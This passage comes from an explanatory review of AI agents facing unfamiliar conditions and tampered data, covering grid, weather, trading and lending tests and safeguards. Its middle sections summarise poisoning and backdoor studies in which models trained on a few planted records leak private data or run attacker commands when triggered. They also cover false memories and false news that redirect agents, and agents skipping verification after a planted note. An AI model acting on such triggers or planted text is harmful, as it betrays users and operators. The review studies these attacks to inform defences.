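GPT-4o's schedules were unsafe because they went far over the site's limit, and they still left most drivers short of energy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also broke the limit on some days, but its average peak was just over half the limit. Its schedules had a lower electricity bill than the solver's because they delivered less energy. When the models used the solver, neither made a mistake in passing on the request or reporting the answer.

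In another test, three newer models calculated the flow of power through standard grids after researchers randomly changed the loads and generator settings. Without a solver, GPT-5.5 misjudged the power on each line by an average of 3 megawatts on a 14-node grid and 99 megawatts on a 118-node grid. With a solver, the average error was below 0.003 megawatts on both grids.

Changing the loads prevents a model from recalling a published answer. But the main results cover only one size of change, so they don't show whether errors grow as conditions become less familiar. The larger errors on larger grids could come from the extra arithmetic.

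Repairing a grid was harder than analysing one, even with a solver. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o 39 test cases, most of them faults such as failed lines or overloads. It repaired three when it had one attempt and no solver, and 17 when it could act, simulate the result with a solver and try again. In the second setup, it fixed eight of 13 cases on the smallest grid but only three of 13 on the largest, where it often ran out of steps. Because that setup added both the solver and repeated attempts, the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

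A solver prevents arithmetic errors by the agent, but it can't correct an outdated description of the grid. If a line has failed and the description still includes it, the solver will give a precise answer for the grid as it was before the failure. GPT-5.4 had a similar problem when, acting as a lender, it relied on a cash forecast that used the wrong interest rate.

Solvers cannot calculate future wind speeds, so when Rojas and colleagues had models forecast a turbine's output, the program could check only that the forecast had the right number of values and that each lay between 0 and 1,500 kilowatts. A forecast could still pass with an error of more than 1,000 kilowatts. A more elaborate prompt with added wind data cut Gemini 3 Flash's average error over 48 hours from 1,031 to 190 kilowatts, but the same change raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error over three hours from 335 to 1,102 kilowatts.

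The improvement at 48 hours may also be overstated. The added wind data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations from the time, so the model probably had more accurate wind figures than any real forecast would have given it.

### How unfamiliar the conditions were

Several of these tests changed the conditions, but in different ways.

| Test | What was new | What the model knew about it |
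|---|---|---|
| Accidents and road works (Wei and colleagues) | Place and extent of the blockage | A description and similar past cases |
| Ambulance and elderly pedestrians (Wei and colleagues) | Type of incident | A description, but no similar cases at first |
| Double failures (Mylonas and colleagues) | Loads and generation, in eight versions of one grid | Data on the altered grid |
| Power flow (Rojas and colleagues) | Randomly changed loads and generator settings | Data on the altered grid |
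| Grid repair (Rojas and colleagues) | Preset faults on three standard grids | Simulation results after each action, for the agent with a solver |
| Car charging (Rojas and colleagues) | No deliberate change | Each car's needs |

All of these tests gave the model an accurate account of the current situation, so they show how a model responds to a change it knows about. A trading agent in a backtest usually has to notice the change first, and the junction example shows how easily a controller could misread it.

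This evidence is much more limited than the evidence from finance. The trading studies include 3,505 agents trading real money, month-long tests at live prices, and replays of several market crises. Wei and colleagues simulated four kinds of incident at one junction, Mylonas and colleagues used eight versions of one grid, and Rojas and colleagues' repair test had 39 cases. None of these three measured how confident the models were, so a bad decision in them might come from overconfidence, poor arithmetic or a misread instruction.

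### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test rare events more cleanly in weather forecasting, because they can delete those events from the training data and see how the model performs. The models in these studies are neural networks trained on weather records, not language models, but an agent that manages a grid or plans an evacuation might rely on their forecasts.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a model called FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the available records contain no example (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, 2026). To make strong cyclones gray swans for the model, the researchers removed all training data from times when air pressure anywhere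 in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest category.

The model underestimated how strong these storms would become. The storms it predicted stopped strengthening at a central pressure of about 980 hectopascals, while the pressure in a Category 5 storm falls below 970. When a forecast began with a very strong storm, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

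Having less data overall does not explain the failure. The researchers trained another version after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping all the strong cyclones. It predicted the Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on all the data, although both somewhat underestimated the storms' strength.

For Hurricane Lee, which intensified very quickly in 2023, Sun and colleagues produced 255 forecasts with each version of the model by varying the starting conditions and the random start of training. Almost all of the forecasts from the version trained on the full data reached Category 5 strength, but none did from the version trained without strong cyclones. Forecasters often use the spread between forecasts to measure uncertainty, but the second version's spread did not include what happened. The researchers wrote that the model gave "no signal that its forecast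 is inaccurate".

The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so those results would not have revealed the problem either. Large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine a cyclone's path.

Examples from elsewhere helped if the physics was similar. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model could still predict some Category 5 storms in that region. Strong storms outside the tropics had equally low pressure but did not help, because they form differently. Wei and colleagues' reference cases came from junctions with different layouts, but they helped because a blocked lane affects traffic in much the same way at each junction.

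### Newer forecasts and the agents that use them

Real record-breaking weather causes similar errors. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with a European forecasting system that solves equations for the atmosphere. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average in 2020, but the physics-based system was better at almost every forecast length for temperatures and winds that broke local records. The AI models' errors grew as the weather exceeded the old record by more, as if that record limited their forecasts.

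These AI models gave single forecasts, and newer ones that produce many possible outcomes do better in some respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found in October that a model called FGN predicted the location of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones better than the European physics-based system. The comparison leaves out 12 other storms because too few forecasts contained a recognisable version of them. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, and the spread of its forecasts did not match the real uncertainty.

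Intensity forecasts have improved too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a model trained on general weather data and a global database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its predictions of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later.

That model can also produce up to 1,000 forecasts at a time, and a set that large is more likely to include a rare outcome than the usual set of 50. But more forecasts help only if the model can produce that outcome. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could have made thousands of forecasts for Hurricane Lee without producing a realistic Category 5 storm.

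An agent that relies on such a forecast could follow its instructions perfectly and still make a disastrous decision. For example, an agent might be told to order an evacuation if at least 5% of forecasts show a Category 5 storm. None of the 255 forecasts for Lee from the model trained without strong cyclones showed one, so the agent would tell people to stay. This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues tested forecasts, not the decisions of agents that use them. A real agent might also have official warnings or pressure readings from the storm.

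Comparing forecasts from several AI weather models may not help an agent much. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same historical data. If three of them predicted that a storm would stay moderate, an agent that counted these as three independent forecasts would be too confident. A physics-based forecast would be a more useful check, because its errors are less likely to come from the same gap in that data.

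## Tests with tampered data

Gaps in a weather record are usually accidental, but someone who can alter an agent's data can deliberately cause errors in the decisions that matter most.

Tampering can reach an agent at four points. The examples in this table concern a lender's agent.

| What the attacker alters | Example | How long the harm lasts | Could the agent detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | False repayments in the loans it learned from | Until developers retrain the model, and sometimes longer | Rarely, because its judgment comes from the same data |
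| Stored memory | A false note that a borrower always repays | Until someone deletes the note | Sometimes, by comparing the note with an outside record |
| Live measurements | A false bank balance | While the false readings continue, although losses may remain | Yes, if it has a second source that the attacker does not control |
| Incoming news | A false report that a large borrower has failed | Often one decision, unless the agent stores the report | Sometimes, by checking another source before acting |

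### How a few altered records reverse a lesson

Suppose the agent learns from 100,000 loans, of which 1,000 date from a recession. As in the earlier restaurant example, a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $500 otherwise. Of the recession borrowers, 60% repaid, so those loans lost an average of $140 each. Someone then relabels 300 of the 400 recession defaults as repayments. The recession loans now appear to have a 90% repayment rate and an average profit of $40 each, so the agent learns to keep lending in a recession.

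This changes only 0.3% of all records. If 95% of the other borrowers repaid, the overall repayment rate rises from 94.65% to 94.95%, which nobody is likely to notice.

Ordinary mistakes do much less damage. If clerks mislabelled 300 loans at random, only about three would be recession loans. Even if they mislabelled a tenth of all loans, the recession repayment rate would appear to be 58%, still far below the 83% needed to break even.

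Random errors in amounts largely cancel out. If they have a standard deviation of $1,000 per loan, they add a standard error of about $32 to the average for the 1,000 recession loans, and four times as many loans would halve it. Targeted relabelling of 0.3% of the record has the same effect however large the record is. Accidental bias, such as the missing failed funds described earlier, doesn't cancel out either, but it isn't deliberately aimed at the worst months.

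In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) tested a targeted attack on small controllers for simulated robots and a simulated car, not on language models. They altered 1% of the training data by making the rarest sequences of moves resemble common ones. The controllers' average reward fell by 83%, and a standard anomaly detector could not tell the altered data from clean data. Even the cautious Conservative Q-Learning method lost 86% of its reward on one walking task.

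Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them, so the missing cases explain only part of the damage. An owner who tested one of these controllers would probably notice such a large loss of performance, but some tampering leaves ordinary performance intact.

### Hidden habits from poisoned training data

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the agent's input contains a particular trigger. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on records of agents serving customers in a simulated shop or navigating websites. In a few records, the agent sent private information to an outsider after the trigger appeared.

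Adding 40 poisoned records to 4,000 clean shop records had no effect, and adding 80 had almost none, but adding 100 made the model leak information in 97% of tasks that contained the trigger. Models with a backdoor completed about as many ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data.

In one test, further training with outcome-reward reinforcement learning raised task success from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate above 99%. None of the training tasks contained the trigger, so the model never lost a reward for leaking. Four data-screening programs each found less than 8% of the directly poisoned records, and one also flagged half of the clean shop records.

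An attacker may not need access to the training data. When tampered web pages misled the agent that was collecting training records, a model trained on those records leaked information in 92% of tasks. Without that training, the same attack worked 41% of the time.

Poisoned text can also plant a backdoor during pre-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models to act as agents using only clean data. With a trigger that can occur naturally in file names, the four-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A prompt counted toward these figures if any of 32 attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the models produced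 the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Neither study used a change in conditions as the trigger. A backdoor triggered only by signs of a crisis could go undetected in every test run under calm conditions, but this is an inference from results on other triggers.

### False memories

Stored memory is easier to correct than a trained habit if someone finds the false entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that instructions planted in one session affected later sessions without further action by the attacker. The agent Hermes was more vulnerable than the agent OpenClaw, partly because Hermes automatically loads its memory when a session starts. Microsoft (2026) points out that a false memory can affect an agent far from the context where it was stored, which makes the cause harder to trace.

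Agents that perform well on clean data can still fail when the data has been tampered with. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) were 91% to 97% accurate without tampering, but had corruption rates of 55% to 67% when their memories contained planted records. Such rates depend heavily on the test setup. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an earlier study that reported attack success rates above 70% on most datasets had largely used idealised conditions.

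Models may register signs of tampering without acting on them. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all stored false facts about users, and warnings in the prompt helped inconsistently. Yet when simple classifiers that read models' internal activity were given one tampered and one clean example, they ranked the tampered one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time.

A rule that favours recent notes, which can help with stale but honest memory, offers no protection against a false note planted yesterday.

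### False holdings and prices

An agent can also lose money by acting sensibly on a false account balance. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two types of agent $5,000 each to trade American stocks in a one-month market replay. One type chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence.

| What was false | Return of the flexible agent | Return of the fixed-sequence agent |
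|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.8% | About +1% |
| Past trades in stored records | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Current holdings | +9.8% | −61.0% |

The false readings showed that the flexible agent held none of one stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest holding averaged 44% of its money instead of 26%. The higher return came from taking more risk in a rising market, so it doesn't show that the agent coped well.

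The fixed-sequence agent's readings always showed that it still had shares to sell. It kept selling until its bets against the market averaged more than six times its capital, and its drawdown reached 92%. Comparing the readings with the simulator's correct log of trades would have exposed the error.

One month is too short to interpret the smaller differences. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.8% when it received false news, far more than without tampering.

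In a test with false prices, Apple and Microsoft shares appeared to fall by about 60% in a day. An agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash. A second source of prices that did not draw on the same false feed would have revealed the problem.

### When an agent and its checker share false data

Power grid operators can have a separate program check an agent's proposals before they take effect. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested such checks on a simulated local grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power the installations export, because too much raises the voltage above the safe limit. Each of the 1,654 cases included requests for a few installations to export more, and the checker calculated whether the resulting voltages would be safe.

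The agent and the checker used the same estimate of the grid's current state, which relied partly on reports from the solar sites. With accurate reports, the checker approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the reports, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. Standard tests for bad data detect conflicts between measurements, but the grid had too few other sensors to expose the false reports.

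A small calculation shows why agreement between two checks can mean so little. Suppose each check wrongly approves 500 of 10,000 unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, both approve only

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25.

Now suppose that 400 of each check's 500 errors come from false data that both checks use, so both approve the same 400 unsafe requests. Each check also wrongly approves 100 of the other 9,600 unsafe requests, and about one of these gets past both. The two checks together therefore approve about 401 unsafe requests, and the second check stops only about 99 of the 500 that the first one missed. If an attacker corrupts the shared data every time, the second check may stop none of the requests that the first one misses.

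Xia compared several remedies. The independent check in the last row read four customers' electricity meters where the voltage was expected to rise most. It added the predicted rise to each reading and required every total to stay within the limit. It then made only part of the change and compared the response with the prediction.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
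|---|---|---|
| Standard check | 95% | 3% |
| Standard check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Standard check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar sites for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing the shared estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| Independent check | 3% | 22% |

The attacker's bias was often too small to detect by only comparing the meters with the estimate. Blending the meter readings into the estimate also worked less well than checking them directly. When both methods rejected about the same share of safe requests, blending let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for direct checking. Every safe request in the study was within 1% of the limit, so the independent check would reject far fewer safe requests in ordinary operation.

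An attack designed to defeat the independent check got 87% of unsafe requests through. The check was less independent than it seemed because it used the solar sites' false reports to predict the voltage rise. After Xia based the prediction on the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20%.

Accidental errors in the grid's records caused similar problems. When the records put a solar site on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases, the standard check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent check 12%. The meters' phase labels came from the same faulty records.

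Language-model agents mostly avoided the standard check's failure, which Xia had expected them to repeat. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 received requests and could read the independent meters. They did so in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false solar data broke the voltage limit, whereas a script that relied on the estimate broke it every time.

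The agents could still skip verification or do it badly. When the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. The agents were also cautious with safe requests, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power requested. The independent check released 96% when it screened the trusting script's proposals.

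In a further test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool, and they used it in at least 93% of cases. Requiring them to use it did not reduce violations, and nearly all the violations came from actions the check had approved. These results come from one simulated grid and one family of models, with 50 cases per condition, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

### False news

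Trading agents seem to be less careful about news than the Claude agents were about voltages. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a GPT-4o-mini agent false information about 15 American stocks. The false information changed the agent's order in 62% of 3,750 trials, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed it in 14% of 3,000. The order never changed in 150 repeats without added text.

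The agent followed its instructions to act on news, but it had no way to verify a report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that trading agents often process inputs without checking where they came from.

More capable models were also vulnerable. When Wang and Saxena mixed the 12 most effective false reports into ordinary headlines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 46% of its decisions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 72%. In a separate test with five strong attacks, GPT-5 changed 45%. The researchers chose attacks that had worked on GPT-4o-mini, so typical false reports may change fewer decisions.

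Whether the agent acted on a report depended partly on its wording. In a small test on one stock, a false report that a chief executive had been arrested changed every decision, but the same claim without a named source changed none.

One false report did little financial harm. In a two-month replay with $10,000 accounts, it changed the final value by an average of $125 or less. Repeated false good news increased the maximum drawdown by 7.9 percentage points, although the accounts ended with more money because prices rose.

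Having several agents discuss the news did not help by itself. False information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions and 74% of a trader's decisions when three analysts debated the news first. The debate turned one false report into apparent agreement among the three analysts. The rate fell to 9% when the analysts instead worked separately on company finances, prices and sentiment, and another agent combined their views. The analysts all read the same news, but the price data were genuine, so the combining agent could check the report against them.

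### Tampering outside tests

People have already tried to tamper with AI memory outside the laboratory, mainly for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft described attempts to make AI assistants remember and recommend particular companies. It found 50 distinct examples in a 60-day review of links in email traffic, but the count does not show how many succeeded.

False news has moved markets too. In April 2013, long before language models traded shares, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes.

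For power grids, Xia cites 46 vulnerabilities that security researchers disclosed in 2025 in three manufacturers' solar equipment and online services. The vulnerabilities show that an attacker could interfere with such equipment, but not that anyone has used them to mislead an agent.

Neither Xia nor Wang and Saxena describe an attack on a working language-model agent that trades or runs a grid. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an agent with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, and an owner could easily mistake a loss caused by false data for a bad trade.

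## Trials of safeguards

The survey that warned about agents with flawed records also proposed remedies: detecting unfamiliar conditions, abstaining, using conservative policies, exploring safely, and having people or fixed rules oversee the agent. Researchers have tried each of these on some learning system, but only a few on language-model agents.

| Safeguard | What a lender might do | What researchers tried it on |
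|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unfamiliar conditions | Watch for changes in applications or defaults | Small language models making single decisions, and reinforcement learners |
| Abstention | Stop approving loans when the evidence conflicts | Language-model agents with tools |
| Ranges that adapt to misses | Widen cash forecasts after each miss | Statistical forecasts, and language models answering questions |
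| Conservative value estimates | Mark down loan types with few past cases | Small controllers for simulated robots |
| Safe exploration | Try a new loan type on a small scale | Simulated robots |
| Stricter limits during rapid change | Accept less risk while conditions are changing | A simulated car |
| Exposure cap | Lend no more than a fixed share of its money | Language-model trading agents |
| Simulator check | Try each plan in a model of the economy first | Random commands to a simulated power grid |
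| Human approval | Ask a manager before making large loans | People judging agents' proposed actions |

### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

An alarm compares recent data with data from normal times, so it can detect only changes that affect the data it monitors. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared alarms on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, that sorted texts into categories or answered multiple-choice questions. Each test used 200 familiar items, then 200 from a changed source. The table gives detection rates for the smaller model first.

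| What the alarm monitored | New kinds of text | Familiar texts in new proportions | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 98% / 97% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 5% |
| How unlike earlier texts the new ones were | 97% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| How often the model chose each answer | 97% / 94% | 95% / 99% | 6% / 10% |

When only the proportions changed, each text still looked ordinary and the model stayed confident, so the first two alarms missed the change. The third detected it after about 36 items.

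A recession could be harder to detect than either change. If it lowered repayments without altering the applications or the agent's answers, none of these three alarms would go off. The lender would need an alarm that monitors repayments, which arrive months later.

Saeed and colleagues set each alarm to go off in at most 5% of unchanged runs, but some went off more often than that on new data. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) guards against this problem in simulated trading and fraud by setting its alarm on one period of normal data and counting false alarms in another.

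Even a 10% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false if changes are rare. Suppose a lender checks 1,000 batches of applications, and the proportions change in 20 of them. At the larger model's rates, the third alarm would detect nearly all 20 changes but also go off in 98 normal batches, so about five in six alarms would be false.

Alarms that detect changes faster usually also raise more false alarms. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents, neither of them a language model, and changed their goal after 20,000 rounds. One alarm took 104 rounds on average to detect the change, but it had gone off 298 times before the change happened. A steadier version took 251 rounds and had gone off 11 times beforehand. The agents' own learning may have triggered some of these early alarms.

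The alarm must also leave enough time to act. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose borrowing will reach its limit in 20 seconds. By the same reasoning as Lorden's bound, the alarm needs about 35 checks to detect the drift, which takes 3.5 seconds at ten checks a second. If the alarm checked only every 30 seconds, the agent could reach its limit before the first check.

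### Agents that should decline to act

Abstention reduces errors by having the model decline to answer when its confidence is low, which leaves some decisions unmade. Saeed and colleagues set a target of at most 10% errors on changed data. On average, the smaller model answered 33% of the items with an error rate of 5%, and the larger answered 60% with an error rate of 6%. Errors still exceeded the target in four of 27 tests for the smaller model and six of 27 for the larger. On two sets of unfamiliar texts, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong between 30% and 60% of the time, so no confidence threshold could have made it reliable there.

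Requiring more confidence after an alarm usually helped. On general-knowledge questions, it cut the share of runs that exceeded the error target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger. On customer requests that often fitted none of the categories, however, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%. The model answered fewer requests but was no more accurate on those it did answer.

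An agent has a harder task, because the reason to stop may appear only after it has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents with tools. Each of the 263 tasks came in two versions that differed in one detail. The agent should complete one version and refuse or ask a question in the other, so an agent that always acted or always refused would get no pair right.

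Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting.

The models did worst when sources contradicted each other, as when a file was dated 2024 but a registry listed it as 2025. On average, they got 28% of these pairs right. A regime shift may first appear as this kind of conflict. For example, a lender's records may show few defaults while the news reports that restaurants are closing.

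In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the task, the agent read the warning and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An alarm that only adds a warning to the agent's input may therefore do little to prevent such failures. A program that blocks the action until someone resolves the conflict would be safer.

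These tasks did not involve markets or changing data, and each model attempted each task only once. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) describes a less drastic option for forecasts, in which a model withholds predictions only for the uncertain part of a period. A lender could then use a forecast for the next three months without relying on one for the whole year.

### Forecast ranges that widen after a miss

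Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that adjusts forecast ranges without assuming anything about how conditions change. It starts from the sizes of past forecast errors. With a 10% target, it chooses a margin that only 10% of those errors exceeded. After each forecast, it updates that percentage:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α(t) is the current percentage, α is the fixed target, and γ sets how fast the rule reacts. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

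In the lender example, cash forecast errors have a standard deviation of $1 million in normal months and $3 million after a shift. The table shows the rule applied to three misses in a row, with margins based on errors from normal months.

| Month after the shift | α(t) | Margin on either side | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | $1.64 million | 58% |
| Second | 0.055 | $1.92 million | 52% |
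| Third | 0.010 | $2.58 million | 39% |
| Fourth | −0.035 | Unlimited | 0% |

In the fourth month, the range covers every possible outcome. The agent can't use it to estimate how much cash the lender needs, so it should abstain. Because an unlimited range always contains the outcome, α(t) then rises by 0.005 a month and stays below zero for seven months in all. Those months count as successes, so a good long-run score can include long periods without a usable forecast.

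Gibbs and Candès prove that, with these settings, the miss rate after T forecasts is within 19/T of the target, however the data change. This margin is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, but 79 points after 24 monthly forecasts, so the result guarantees almost nothing over two years.

The update rule also implies a tighter limit. If α(t) starts at 0.10, the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the number of forecasts by more than 2.9. But all the excess misses can come in the first three months of a crisis, when one miss may be enough to bankrupt the lender. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole series.

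A long calm period can leave the lender less prepared for a crisis. Twenty months without a miss would raise α(t) to 0.20, lowering the range's target coverage to only 80% of outcomes. A crisis could then cause five misses in a row before the range became unlimited.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of share-price volatility from a standard statistical model. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, coverage fell far below the target with a fixed α but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive ranges. But they measured coverage over periods of about two years, which would hide several bad days at the start. They also set γ to 0.005, so it takes 23 misses in a row to bring α(t) from 0.10 to below zero. With a larger γ, the ranges adapt sooner but fluctuate more in normal times.

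*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports tests of related methods with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B in which the source of the questions changed. The models answered questions but took no actions. Any such rule also needs quick feedback on whether its last forecast was right. A lender, for example, knows its cash balance within a month but may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

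### Conservative estimates and small trials

In an earlier example, a lender switched from its main type of loan, with 10,000 past cases, to one with only four, because their estimated profits were $0 and $740. The standard errors were $10 and $500. A conservative estimate subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, such as

conservative value = estimated profit − 2 × standard error.

The main type of loan then scores −$20 and the other −$260, so the lender keeps making the loans it knows. Conservative Q-Learning applies a similar idea to multi-step plans.

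The lender may also miss good opportunities. If the rare loans really earned $300 each, their typical score after four loans would be −$700. The lender would need about 40 of them before their typical score exceeded the main type's.

The penalty also does little when a familiar action stops working. It is large for actions that are missing from the record, but a recession can make the most common action in the record a bad one. After a recession begins, the 10,000 old loans still produce a standard error of $10 and a penalty of $20, even if each new loan now loses $140.

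Safe exploration means limiting the damage while an agent tries unfamiliar actions. The lender could make 36 more of the rare loans, bringing the total to 40. If it could lose at most $2,000 on each, the trial would risk no more than $72,000. The lender would still learn little about a recession from a trial during a boom.

In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), people labelled dangerous moves by simulated robots so that a program could learn to block such moves. The labelling took about three hours for two of the tasks and five for another. Each judgment took about a tenth of a second because the only danger was hitting an obstacle. Deciding whether an unusual loan is dangerous would take much longer.

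### Stricter limits while conditions change

An agent that will eventually adapt can still do harm while it is adapting. In July 2026, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed accepting less risk when conditions seem likely to change faster than an agent can learn. The method forecasts the size of the coming change, A, and compares it with C, a threshold based on past changes from which the agent recovered in time. When A is larger than C,

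risk limit = normal limit − λ(A/C − 1).

If the normal limit is 10% and λ is 5 percentage points, a change twice as large as C lowers the limit to 5%. A "shield" then replaces any action above the limit with the safest one available. The method can also penalise risky actions during training.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a reinforcement learner that drove a car into simulated motorway traffic, not on a language model. The table gives the share of steps with a collision or a dangerously small gap, averaged over ten runs.

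| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The combination did best just after a change, but its lead over the shield alone could be due to chance. The shield alone did better on the other two measures.

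This test provides little evidence about a lasting regime shift, because traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step. The 1,000 steps after one change therefore contained about 500 more. Tomashevskiy also did not report how well the car did its job, and a car could be very safe without doing it, for example by never merging. The method could also fail in a new kind of crisis, because its forecasts and threshold both come from past changes, so it might not detect the danger until too late.

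### Limits on exposure

A fixed cap on shareholdings limits losses even if the agent doesn't detect that conditions have changed. If an agent can hold at most 30% of its money in shares, a 50% market fall costs it at most 15% of its money (0.30 × 50%), however confident it was. A fully invested agent would lose half.

The cap costs money in normal times. Suppose shares return 10% a year and cash returns 3%. Over ten years, a fully invested agent turns $100 into $259. An agent capped at 30% in shares, with the rest in cash, earns 5.1% a year and ends with $164. If the market then halves, the fully invested agent has $130 and the capped agent has $140. With these returns, the capped agent comes out ahead only if the crash arrives within about 11 years. An owner who could not survive a 50% loss might want the cap whenever the crash comes.

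The 15% limit assumes that the agent doesn't buy more shares during the fall. If it kept buying to bring its holding back to 30%, it could lose almost 19%. A cap can also miss related risks. For example, a lender that limits its loans to restaurants might lend the rest of its money to restaurant suppliers.

Language-model agents have traded under such limits. The cash rule in rta-bench-1 reduced drawdowns. Software in DX Terminal Pro rejected oversized trades, but nobody measured the effect of changing those hard limits.

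*Agentic Trading* (2026) describes limits that respond to the market. A drawdown stop halts trading after a set loss, such as 5% from the peak. Volatility scaling shrinks positions as prices become more volatile, so an agent would hold a third as much if volatility tripled. Both restrict trading less than a cap does in normal times, but neither limits the loss from a sudden fall. If a market closes normally and reopens 20% lower, a fully invested agent with a 5% stop loses 20%.

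Many trading systems have only controls of this kind. In a review of 15 systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that FinMem becomes less aggressive only after losing money, and that TradingGroup has stop-losses but cannot detect a shock on its own. All 15 are also delayed while the language model produces its answer.

### Trying actions in a simulator first

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) tested a program that simulates an agent's commands before they reach a power grid. The agent can propose opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting supply to some customers. The program calculates the resulting power flows and releases the command only if the grid would stay connected and within its limits. Otherwise, it blocks the command and alerts an operator.

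A random program stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 simulated attacks. A check of the commands' format let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield released none, but this was inevitable because the same grid model decided which actions were unsafe and which ones to release. Rafy therefore also made the real grid differ from the model.

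| Size of the error in the model | Unsafe actions released when customers' demand differed | Unsafe actions released when lines could carry less |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Up to 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

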